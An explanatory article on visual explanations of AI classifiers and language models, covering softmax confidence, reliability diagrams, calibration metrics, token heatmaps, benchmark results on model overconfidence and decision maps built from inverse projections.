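# Visual explanations of AI models: showing overconfidence, class boundaries and faults, and the expertise they assume

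## Classifiers, confidence and the people who inspect them

Visual explanations of AI models are charts and images that people use to examine how a trained model turns inputs into outputs. They belong to explainable AI, a research field that tries to make the workings of such models understandable, and they borrow many methods from data visualisation. In a typical case, an engineer might use them to check a model that identifies skin diseases from photographs. The engineer may want to know whether the model's probabilities for its diagnoses are too high, at what point a small change in a photograph changes the diagnosis, and which parts of the photograph a wrong diagnosis depended on.

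Such a model is a classifier, a function that takes n numbers as input and returns one class from a fixed set. Each number is a feature. For a photograph, the features are the brightness values of its pixels, and for a patient they might be age, weight and blood pressure. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) separates classification from regression, where the output is a continuous quantity such as a price. Developers fit a classifier's rule to training data, which are inputs already labelled with the correct class, rather than writing the rule by hand.

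### From scores to confidence

The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used library of machine-learning software, contains an example small enough to follow on paper. In scikit-learn's *Logistic Regression 3-class Classifier* the task is to tell three species of iris apart by two features, the length and the width of the sepal (one of the outer leaves of the flower). The model does not arrive at a species directly. It first computes one raw score per species, which researchers call a logit and which can be any real number. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, sets out the usual way of turning such scores into probabilities, a formula named softmax. With three classes and scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of class 1 is

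p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

and the other two probabilities have z₂ or z₃ on top instead. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the three results add up to one. Here is the calculation for one flower, with invented scores:

| Species | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Probability if all scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| setosa | 1 | 2.72 | 9.0% | 1.6% |
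| versicolor | 3 | 20.09 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| virginica | 2 | 7.39 | 24.5% | 11.7% |

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, here versicolor, and that probability is its confidence, here 66.5%. Doubling every score, as in the last column, leaves the species in the same order, so the prediction is still versicolor, but the confidence rises to 86.7%. Two models can therefore give the same answers with very different confidence, and counting correct answers won't reveal the difference. Valdenegro-Toro likewise criticises accuracy as a measure because it takes account only of which class came top.

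Penso notes that softmax output has the mathematical form of a probability distribution but does not necessarily match the true probabilities of the classes, so a confidence of 66.5% may not mean a 66.5% chance of being right. To check, one collects all the flowers to which the model gave about 80% confidence and counts how many it classified correctly. The model is calibrated at that level if about 80 in 100 are right, and overconfident if only 65 are. A model is overconfident on a group of predictions when its average confidence is higher than the share it gets right. A single confident mistake does not establish this, since even a perfectly calibrated model gets about 20 in 100 wrong at 80% confidence. The same model can also be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, as Valdenegro-Toro points out, so researchers plot accuracy against confidence in a reliability diagram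 instead of relying on one overall figure.

Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence the worse of the two errors because it gives "a false sense of security". Penso's example is medical imaging, where a system sends images with low-confidence predictions to a physician for review. If the model is overconfident, some of its wrong diagnoses never reach the physician. Neural networks are more accurate than the older methods they replaced, but more prone to overconfidence. Penso attributes part of the problem to training, which rewards a network for raising the probability of the correct label. A network can keep fitting those probabilities more closely to the training examples without a matching change in accuracy.

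### Zones and boundaries

Because the iris classifier uses only two features, a plot can show all its predictions within a chosen range of measurements. Sepal length goes on the horizontal axis and sepal width on the vertical, so each flower is a point on the plane. A program runs the classifier at every point of a fine grid and colours the point by the predicted species. Each coloured region is a decision zone, the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to one class, and the line where two colours meet is a decision boundary. A flower right beside the boundary would be classified as a different species if its sepal were a fraction of a millimetre longer. A related scikit-learn example, *Plot classification probability*, also shows the probabilities, with a panel for each class and a last panel for the most probable class at every point.

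On the boundary between versicolor and virginica, the two species have equal scores and therefore equal probabilities, so neither can exceed 50%. Where all three zones meet, each species has a probability of one third. Confidence rises away from the boundaries. In logistic regression, the simple kind of classifier used in the iris example, each score is a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant. The boundary between two species is therefore a straight line, and the gap between their scores grows in proportion to the distance from that line. Softmax turns a growing gap into a probability ever closer to 100%. Given an iris with a sepal half a metre long, far beyond anything in the training data, the classifier would probably assign a species with nearly 100% confidence.

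More elaborate models behave in much the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network amounts to many linear pieces joined together, and it almost always gives high confidence far from the training data. For bounded inputs such as images, they devised a training method that lowers this confidence while leaving the test error about the same. A model may therefore be highly confident deep inside a decision zone whether it was trained on many similar examples or none, and a plot of the zones alone does not show which.

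Researchers can try to show the difference by colouring the plane by uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro does this for Two Moons, an artificial dataset of two half-moon shapes, one for each class. The background colour shows entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but the pictures differ noticeably between methods of estimating it. The part of the uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of training data has no true value to check the pictures against.

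### Inputs with thousands of features

The iris plot uses only two of the four measurements that the dataset records for each flower. With images, the gap between the number of features and the number of axes is far larger. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) uses colour photographs of house numbers, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so even an image this small is a point in a space of 2,352 dimensions. Decision zones and boundaries are defined there just as they are for irises, but nobody can draw them. A coarse grid with ten steps along each axis needs 100 points for two features, but for these images the number of points would be a 1 followed by 2,352 zeros. Plotting just two of the pixels would not help, because two pixels reveal almost nothing about which digit a photograph shows.

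A projection avoids this problem by using axes that don't stand for particular features. It places each data point on a flat plot so that, as far as possible, inputs that are close together in the full space are also close together on the plot. Readers should look at which points are neighbours, since left, right, up and down usually have no fixed meaning.

Some distortion is unavoidable when a projection flattens high-dimensional data onto a page. At most three points can all be equally far from one another on a flat page, whereas 2,353 points can in a space of 2,352 dimensions. To fit such an arrangement onto the page, a projection has to separate some neighbours or push together some points that were far apart. It also shows only the inputs it is given, as dots with blank space between them. To fill that space and produce a decision map, an image in which every pixel has the colour of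 a predicted class, researchers need another method that converts points on the page back into full inputs.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model performs a classification at each step of writing text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four). It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, normalises the scores into probabilities, and uses these to choose the next token. To write more, it appends that token to the text and runs again. The classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, which usually number in the tens of thousands or more.

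In one example, a model given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" continues with "Rome". As with a species name, one can ask whether the answer's probability is too high, what change to the prompt would make the model answer "Paris", and which words the answer depended on. But a token's probability is not the probability that a statement is true. A correct reply might begin with "Rome" or "It", and the model divides its probability between the two, so neither figure measures how likely the finished reply is to be right. Partly for this reason, researchers also have language models state their confidence in words or numbers, a technique that Valdenegro-Toro lists as verbalized uncertainty.

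### Who looks at the pictures

Developers build, test and repair models, and they know how training works. Five of the nine people who tried out *explAIner* (2019), an interactive system for explaining neural networks, were developers. They were familiar with TensorFlow, Google's software for building networks, and its charting tool TensorBoard. Two others were doctoral students who analysed language data but had no experience with deep learning, and the remaining two counted as novices.

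Domain experts, such as doctors or loan officers, know the subject of the model's answers. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) groups them with data scientists as "data experts" and assumes that they generally lack expertise in the technical details of learning algorithms. *VisRuler* (2021), which presents a tool for finance, social care and health care, observes that domain experts may distrust a model because they do not know how it learned from its training data, while machine learning specialists often know little about the data of a particular profession. For example, a radiologist may recognise that a highlighted patch on a scan has no medical meaning without knowing how the program computed the highlighting.

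Lay users, such as patients, applicants refused a bank loan and most people who talk to a chatbot, have neither kind of knowledge. Managers and auditors are harder to place, since they may know their business thoroughly but nothing about the model. According to Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, such people increasingly work with visual explanations that researchers first developed for debugging.

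The word "expert" can mean an expert in AI or in the field where the AI is used. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) sorts 542 published visualisation techniques by intended reader. It counts 424 techniques for practitioners or domain experts, 204 for AI experts, 113 for developers and 104 for beginners, with some techniques serving more than one group. On these figures, the typical intended reader is someone like a doctor. But a tool meant for doctors may still assume that they can read a projection, which takes AI expertise that medical training does not provide.

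### Three views of the pictures

Researchers in visual analytics, the field that combines interactive charts with computation, mostly treat visual explanations as tools for experts. Chatzimparmpas describes dashboards that let expert users oversee a model, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and intervene using their own knowledge. *UnProjection* (2021) likewise presents visualisation as a way to help a user "understand, debug, and improve" a complex model. Chatzimparmpas acknowledges that many people struggle with such dashboards, particularly at first, and recommends both teaching them to read the charts and building simpler systems.

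Critics hold that a picture can look informative yet show something other than what the model has learned. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, found that the decision maps they studied depict only a surface within the space of possible inputs and so do not show the model's behaviour elsewhere. Watkin and colleagues, who design decision maps themselves, warn that a map broken into many small islands can suggest a fault in a classifier that has none. Heatmaps colour the parts of an input by how much they contributed to the output, but Lincroft and colleagues, summing up earlier research, report that heatmaps often look much the same whether or not the model has learned anything.

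Some designers want to make the tools usable by people without AI training. PatchLens, by Lincroft and colleagues, lets them manipulate a language model's internal states in a web browser. The user drags an intermediate state from one run of the model onto another and sees the answer change from "Rome" to "Paris". Truss and colleagues keep the existing pictures and add a plain-language explanation beside each one, which an AI model generates from the image. *SketchXplain* (2026) argues that the usual visual formats remain too complex for lay users and replaces them with simple sketches, on the hypothesis that people understand sketches quickly and intuitively.

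## How charts show that a model is overconfident

The standard chart for showing overconfidence is the reliability diagram, which *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) traces back to a 1920 table of rain forecasts. In that table, published in the *Monthly Weather Review*, C. Hallenbeck sorted the forecasts into ten groups by their stated probability, so readers could compare each probability with how often rain had followed. *Calibrate* notes that many researchers still use ten groups or fewer.

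### Building a reliability diagram

Suppose a classifier has made 1,000 predictions on test cases that were not in its training data and that someone has labelled with their correct classes. For each prediction, a program records the model's confidence and whether the predicted class was right. It sorts the predictions into intervals of confidence, known as bins, and computes each bin's mean confidence and accuracy, which is the share of predictions that were right. It draws one dot per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, and adds a diagonal line where the two are equal. A dot below the diagonal marks a bin where the model is overconfident.

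Accuracy has to be measured over a group of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. Many charts put each dot at the middle of its bin, but Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends putting it at the bin's mean confidence. If most of the predictions between 0.9 and 1 have a confidence of 0.99, a dot at 0.95 can make an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is.

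Here are invented results for the 1,000 predictions, in three bins:

| Confidence | Cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.080 |

All three dots lie below the diagonal, and the distance grows with confidence. To reduce the chart to one number, researchers most often use the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, in which each bin counts in proportion to the number of cases it holds:

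ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

The sum runs over the bins b, where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total number of cases. The last column of the table adds up to 0.129, so this model's confidence differs from its accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average.

The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign of each gap, so a model that was underconfident by the same amounts would also score 0.129. To show the direction, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers, which is positive when a model is overconfident overall. Scale AI's leaderboard for the question set Humanity's Last Exam uses a root-mean-square version of the formula, which gives large gaps more weight.

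A model can have a low ECE without being useful. Xenopoulos and colleagues trained a network on a single feature that had no connection with the classes. The network always gave a probability of 50% to a class that made up half the data, so its reliability diagram was a single dot on the diagonal and its ECE was zero. A hypothetical model that gives 90% to every member of the class and 10% to everything else would separate the classes perfectly, yet its ECE would be 0.1, partly because 100% of the cases it scores at 90% are members, rather than 90% of them.

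The Brier score ranks these two models more sensibly. It is the mean of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The network that always predicts 50% scores 0.25, and the second model scores 0.01. But the score mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, so it cannot replace the diagram either.

The usual diagram also shows only the top class. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes two hypothetical classifiers given the same road scene. Both give 90% to "no creature", but one gives the remaining 10% to "person" and the other to "animal". A self-driving car might have to act differently in the two cases, but a chart of top-class confidence shows them as identical. The paper also includes a constructed three-class model that always gives 60% to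 its top class and is right 60% of the time. Its only dot sits on the diagonal, even though for some of its predictions a class to which it gives 10% never occurs.

### Errors that cancel out

A dot can lie on the diagonal even when the model is overconfident on some of the cases in that bin. Suppose a bin holds 500 cases, all with a confidence of 0.90, and the model is right on 400 of them and on half of the other 100. Its accuracy is 450 out of 500, or 0.90, so the dot lies on the diagonal. But the model is underconfident by 10 points on the large group and overconfident by 40 points on the small one. If the 100 cases were skin photographs from one clinic with an old camera, the doctors there would be relying on predictions that had a confidence of 90% but were right only half the time.

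All 500 cases have the same confidence, so more bins would not separate them, and the analyst has to split them by something else. Lane describes a grouping diagram, which divides each bin into two groups of inputs whose accuracies differ as much as possible and plots both. In this example, it could show one dot at 1.0 and another at 0.5. The method needs the feature values of every case as well as the model's outputs.

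In Calibrate, a tool built by Xenopoulos and colleagues, the user chooses the groups. The tool runs inside a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines program code with its results, and shows a histogram of each feature next to the reliability diagram. When the user drags the mouse across part of a histogram, such as ages 45 and over, the tool draws a separate reliability curve for those cases. Dragging across a range of confidence on the reliability diagram shows a table of the cases in that range.

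They demonstrate it on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica released in 2016. They trained three kinds of model to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The horizontal axis shows the predicted probability of reoffending, so a point below the diagonal means the model rates people as more likely to reoffend than they are. Over all defendants, the three models were mostly well calibrated, except for the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) at the ends of its range. Where its predictions averaged about 90%, only about 75% of the defendants had reoffended.

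The table of cases showed that the defendants in this region were fairly young, with an average age of 33. The models had not been given age as a feature, so the researchers drew separate curves for defendants aged 45 and over. All three models systematically overestimated the risk for this group. Adding age as a feature improved calibration for older defendants and had little effect on accuracy.

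The case shows that a model can work badly for one group even when its overall diagram looks good. It is weaker evidence for the tool, because the user still had to suspect that age mattered. Four practitioners who had said they filtered their data by hand to make such comparisons tried Calibrate on census data and liked it. Nobody measured whether they found more faults with it than without it, a limitation that Xenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

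Overconfidence about rare classes can go unnoticed in a similar way. Another of their experiments used artificial data with ten classes, one of which made up 90% of the cases. The curve for that class followed the diagonal, while the curves for the nine rare classes fell below it. Rebalancing the training data, a common remedy for rare classes, made calibration worse because the model became severely underconfident about the common class and severely overconfident about the rare ones.

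### Bin counts and sample sizes

The number of bins can change what the diagram appears to show. Using few bins hides local faults because each dot averages over a wide range of confidence, while using many makes the dots vary at random because each rests on a handful of cases. Xenopoulos and colleagues show a random forest trained on breast cancer data whose diagram leads to quite different conclusions with eight bins and with ten. The choice between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of cases also matters. One of their models looked well calibrated when the bins had equal numbers of cases, but bins of equal width showed a problem between 0.5 and 0.9. The practitioners mostly kept their software's default or used between 10 and 20 bins.

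Calibrate can also replace the bins with a curve. It trains a second, small model to predict the outcome from the original model's confidence alone, then plots the predictions. The curve barely changed when the researchers varied its settings. However, the small model can add steps to the curve, and one of the four practitioners mistook these for real changes in calibration.

Sample size matters because the accuracy in a bin is only an estimate. If a dot shows an accuracy of 0.80 based on 500 cases, the 95% range for the true accuracy is about 0.76 to 0.83. With 20 cases, the range is about 0.58 to 0.92. An ordinary reliability diagram draws both dots the same size, so analysts often add error bars or put a histogram of the predictions under the diagram. Lane also describes bootstrapping, in which a program draws many new samples from the test set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the calibration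 error for each to see how much it varies. Chance alone almost always gives a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above zero, so a small value needs this kind of check before anyone treats it as a fault.

### Confidence far from the training data

A reliability diagram covers inputs like those in the test set. To see how a model behaves on other inputs, researchers can colour the input space by confidence, as they do by class or entropy. Decision maps can use the same shading for models with more than two features. For ReLU networks, the shading usually shows confidence rising away from the training data, where ideally the colour would fade to neutral.

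Hein and colleagues proved why this happens. Such a network has finitely many linear pieces, so a straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a piece it never leaves. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate, and so does the gap between any two scores.

With two classes, this gap alone determines the confidence, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62%. If we ignore the constants, the gap at ten times the distance is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, even though there is no new evidence for the class. Hein and colleagues showed that the confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction unless two classes have identical weights in the outer pieces, which hardly ever happens in a trained network.

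Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides all scores by a constant that developers choose using held-out data, but confidence still rises with distance. Dividing by five reduces the score gap from 5 to 1 and the confidence to 73%, but at five times the distance the confidence is back at 99.3%. A radial basis function network avoids this problem because it computes each score from the input's closeness to the training examples, which shrinks toward zero with distance. Far from these examples, all scores are nearly equal, so a network with ten classes gives each class about 10%.

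The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, which limit how extreme an image can be. Measurements on images still show substantial overconfidence. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. On new photographs of the same kinds, its mean confidence was 98% and its accuracy was 94%. Its mean confidence was 84% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten kinds, and 87% on random noise.

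They also compared ways to reduce overconfidence. The training method of Hein and colleagues, which uses noise images as examples of what the network should be unsure about, lowered confidence on random noise to 10%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. Confidence on house numbers was still 82%. Tang and colleagues trained instead on artificial images that blend features of different training images. This lowered confidence on house numbers to 13%, but raised the error rate on ordinary photographs from 5.8% to 7.5%. Confidence was still 65% on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other objects. A neutral colour in one unfamiliar region therefore does not guarantee low confidence in another.

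In the mid-2010s, researchers demonstrated overconfidence with "fooling images", patterns that looked like nothing in particular to people but that networks assigned to a class with high confidence. In a later example, *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained a second network to produce images that a small classifier labelled as chosen digits, clothes or animals with near certainty, although the images did not resemble the classifier's training data. Such images prove that a model can be confident about meaningless inputs, but because researchers had to search for them, they are little evidence of how often a model is overconfident in ordinary use.

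### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The confidence that a chart or interface shows for a language model can come from token probabilities, a percentage the model writes, or agreement between repeated answers. These are different quantities, so readers need to know which one is shown.

Token probabilities require no extra computation, because the model already uses them to choose each next token. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that many commercial providers do not give access to these probabilities, and cite evidence that training on human feedback distorts them.

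Any chatbot can be prompted to give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer is right, but that percentage is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they turn out to be right. An experiment in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) supports this point. Three language models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

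To measure agreement between repeated answers, a program sends the model the same question several times with some randomness switched on. If seven out of ten answers name the same city, the confidence is 70%. This needs no access to the inside of the model, but it takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it all ten times.

A model's ECE can vary widely with the source of the confidence scores. Xu and colleagues gave expert-level chemistry questions to Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024 that got about 30% of them right. The ECE was 51 percentage points for stated confidence, 59 for a method based on three repeated answers and 29 for token probabilities. The wording of the request also mattered. On the same subject, the ECE of GPT-4o's stated confidence fell from 49 points to 16 when the researchers asked it to estimate how many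 of ten questions it could answer, separately from answering them. These models are out of date, but an ECE still depends on both the model and how its confidence is measured.

### Colouring the tokens

A token heatmap shows the model's output with each token's background coloured according to its probability. Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability, because the probabilities of long texts are too small to handle conveniently. To draw the heatmap, a program converts each log probability back to a probability by raising e to that power, then picks the matching colour from a scale, for example from white for 100% to dark red for 0%.

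Here is a short answer to the question of when the Colosseum opened, with invented values and with each word treated as one token:

| Token | Log probability | Probability | A likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.92 | 40% | The |
| opened | −0.36 | 70% | was |
| in | −0.05 | 95% | around |
| 80 | −0.22 | 80% | 79 |
| AD | −0.69 | 50% | CE |

The log probabilities add up to −2.24, so the probability of the whole sentence is exp(−2.24), or about 11%.

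The example also shows the main objection to such heatmaps, which is that they mark uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about facts. The two darkest words are "It" and "AD", where the uncertainty was only between equivalent wordings. Only the colour of "80" reflects uncertainty about the fact, and it is paler than three of the other four. A reader who assumed that the red words were the doubtful ones would check the wrong part of the sentence. A sentence probability of 11% is just as misleading, because each choice between equivalent wordings lowers it.

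The opposite error is also possible. The model computes each probability from the text so far, so if it has already written a wrong name, the rest of the false statement may have high probabilities and stay white.

The objection holds for free text but is much weaker where the wording is fixed. In a multiple-choice test the model answers with a single letter, and Xu and colleagues used the probability of that first token as the model's confidence. Similarly, when a model can only choose between "yes" and "no", its probability isn't split among synonyms. For free text, one would have to add up the probabilities of every sentence that gives the year as 80. Nobody can list them all, but a program can sample twenty answers, treat "80 AD" and "AD 80" as the same, and count how many give that year. This is the agreement method again, and it produces one number for the fact instead of a colour for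 each word.

A heatmap of free text is best read as a chart of how predictable each token was. A reader who knows the subject can use it to find a name or a date where the model had a close second choice. The colours do not show whether the first choice was right or whether a probability of, say, 80% was too high, and people may read more into them than the designer intended.

### How overconfident current models are

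*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) compared the confidence of six models that judge other models' answers. The judges assessed whether each of 9,852 test items contained a particular type of hallucination, such as a false fact, a claim that the source text does not support or a violated instruction. Five of the judges were decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. The sixth, OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-6 Sol, wrote its probabilities in its answer.

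| Judge | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Share of errors made at 0.9 confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| jev, pplx, clef and d1 | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.083 to 0.136 | 10% to 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.18 | 0.187 | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.157 | 69% |

All six judges were overconfident on average. GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88% of its decisions, and those decisions contained 69% of its errors. If its confidence carried no information, they would have contained about 88% of its errors. A reviewer who checked only the decisions below 0.9 would read about 12% of all decisions and find about 31% of the errors. Part of the difference between judges may come from the source of the confidence, because GPT-6 Sol states a percentage and the other judges' confidence comes from label probabilities. However, GPT-6 Luna, a decision model that uses label probabilities, had the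 largest overconfidence gap.

The kind of task affected overconfidence more than the choice of model did. Among the decision models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in the overconfidence gap and the model for 15%. Liu and colleagues show this by drawing a separate reliability diagram for each type of hallucination. When GPT-6 Luna judged whether answers agreed with a source text, its accuracy stayed below 50% at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95, and it wrongly flagged 70% of the sound answers. A single diagram for all types would have averaged these poor results with better ones from other types.

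Other recent tests do not find overconfidence everywhere. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models to read values from images of charts, in 102 trials per model, and recorded their stated confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
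| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Four of the six models were underconfident on average, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly overconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence closely matched its average accuracy, but this could happen even if the model gave 98% to every answer, including the wrong ones. The trials also reused 34 questions in three variants, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of trials on separate questions would.

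ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about the exact wording of books. Its stated probabilities fell almost entirely near 25%, the value for a pure guess among four options, or between 80% and 100%. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than a program that guessed at random and always stated 25%.

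Gemini 3.1 Pro, the overconfident model in Sánchez's chart-reading test, tied for the best Brier score in this test. Together with the results of Liu and colleagues, this suggests that a model's overconfidence depends on the kind of task, and that a diagram from one task is a poor guide to how overconfident the model is on another.

### Confidence without an answer key

A reliability diagram plots a model's accuracy against its confidence, and computing accuracy requires knowing the correct answers. When a hospital starts using a classifier on images from a new scanner, it can plot the classifier's confidence on the first day and may see that confidence has dropped or is high for certain patients. It can't tell whether the confidence is too high until physicians have established the diagnoses. A reliability diagram from the old scanner is evidence only to the extent that the new images resemble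 the old ones. Token heatmaps and maps of confidence over the input space also can't show that a model is overconfident without labelled cases.

Open problems in mathematics are an extreme case, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses the methods of calculus to study curved spaces. The model had to choose problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly posed. The model attempted the other 87 and solved nine, with proofs that the program Lean could check.

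| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The model gave a mean probability of 61.7% that it would solve a problem, but it solved 10.3% of them. If its stated probabilities had been accurate, it would have solved about 54 problems. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

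All five dots lie far below the diagonal, but the last is based on only one problem, and the 37.5% in the bin before it represents three solved out of eight. The rise across the first four bins is more informative. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 0.75, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the stated probabilities to decide which problems to try first, but not as estimates of the chance of success.

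The size of the gap may also be partly due to how the problems were chosen. A model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated, so the gap might have been smaller if mathematicians had chosen them. Some of the solved problems were also closely related and were solved by the same argument, so the chart reflects fewer than nine independent successes.

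## How class boundaries are drawn in two dimensions

To see where a model switches from one class to another, researchers need a plot of the inputs, unlike a reliability diagram, which groups predictions by confidence. When the inputs have only two features, as in the iris example, researchers can colour the whole plane by predicted class. When there are hundreds of features, they usually project the inputs onto two dimensions and draw a scatterplot, colouring each dot by its predicted class.

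### What a scatterplot leaves blank

A scatterplot shows the model's behaviour only at the dots. Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea argue in *Image-based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries* that users can only guess where a boundary runs between two groups of dots, and will often guess wrong because boundaries can have complicated shapes. A decision map fills the blank space with the class the model predicts there. It therefore covers inputs that were not in the training data, such as those the model will receive in use.

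The demonstration used 2,310 samples from outdoor images, each with 19 features such as contrast and average colour, in seven classes such as sky, foliage and brick. Of the three classifiers trained, logistic regression was 89% accurate and a support vector machine 87%. The third, a nearest-neighbour classifier, was 95% accurate. It gives each input the most common class among the five closest training examples. The three looked almost the same in scatterplots, but in the maps the nearest-neighbour classifier's zone for one class extended far into an area that the other two assigned to a different class.

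All three maps had the same dots in the same places, so the layout could not have caused the difference. Accuracy figures alone would not have shown which kinds of input the classifiers disagreed about. The researchers also used the zones to explain why the nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate, but the colours alone cannot support that explanation because they show only where the classifiers disagree, not which of them is right.

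*Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues, 2019) explains how to read the images. A few compact zones with smooth edges suggest that the classifier separates the classes easily, while many scattered zones with winding edges suggest the opposite. A small island of one colour inside another may mark a misclassification or a problem with the training data.

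### Following one pixel

*Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Machado and Telea, 2023) describes the procedure that most decision maps follow. Suppose a developer has trained a classifier f to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, each a list of 784 brightness values. A projection P gives every training image a pair of coordinates on the page. A program fits an inverse projection, P⁻¹, which turns any pair of coordinates back into 784 brightness values. It then lays a grid over the page, for example 400 by 400 pixels, and computes a colour for each of the 160,000 pixels.

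Take a pixel that lies between the dot for a handwritten 4 and the dot for a 9, one unit from the 4 and three units from the 9. No training image has these coordinates, so the inverse projection has to construct one. An early method named iLAMP does this by averaging the images whose dots are nearby, with more weight on the closer ones. In a simplified version with two dots and weights inversely proportional to distance, the 4 has a weight of 0.75 and the 9 a weight of 0.25. If the stroke that closes the top of the 9 has a brightness of 200 and the 4 has 0 in the same place, the artificial image has

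0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 200 = 50

The result is a 4 with a faint bar across the top. The program passes this image to f like any other input. If f returns 70% for "4" and 28% for "9", the program colours the map pixel as a 4, perhaps in a paler shade because the confidence is low. Two units further on, the weights are reversed, the bar has a brightness of 150, and f may well return "9". The boundary on the map lies where the colour changes between these two pixels.

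In symbols, the colour of a pixel p is f(P⁻¹(p)). The procedure uses only the model's predictions, not a formula for the boundary or access to the model's internals, so it works for any classifier whose input is a fixed list of features. Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea also construct several artificial inputs within each pixel, colour the pixel by the majority class, and make it greyer the more the predictions disagree.

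### Three methods

The three methods that Wang, Machado and Telea compared differ mainly in how they obtain P and P⁻¹.

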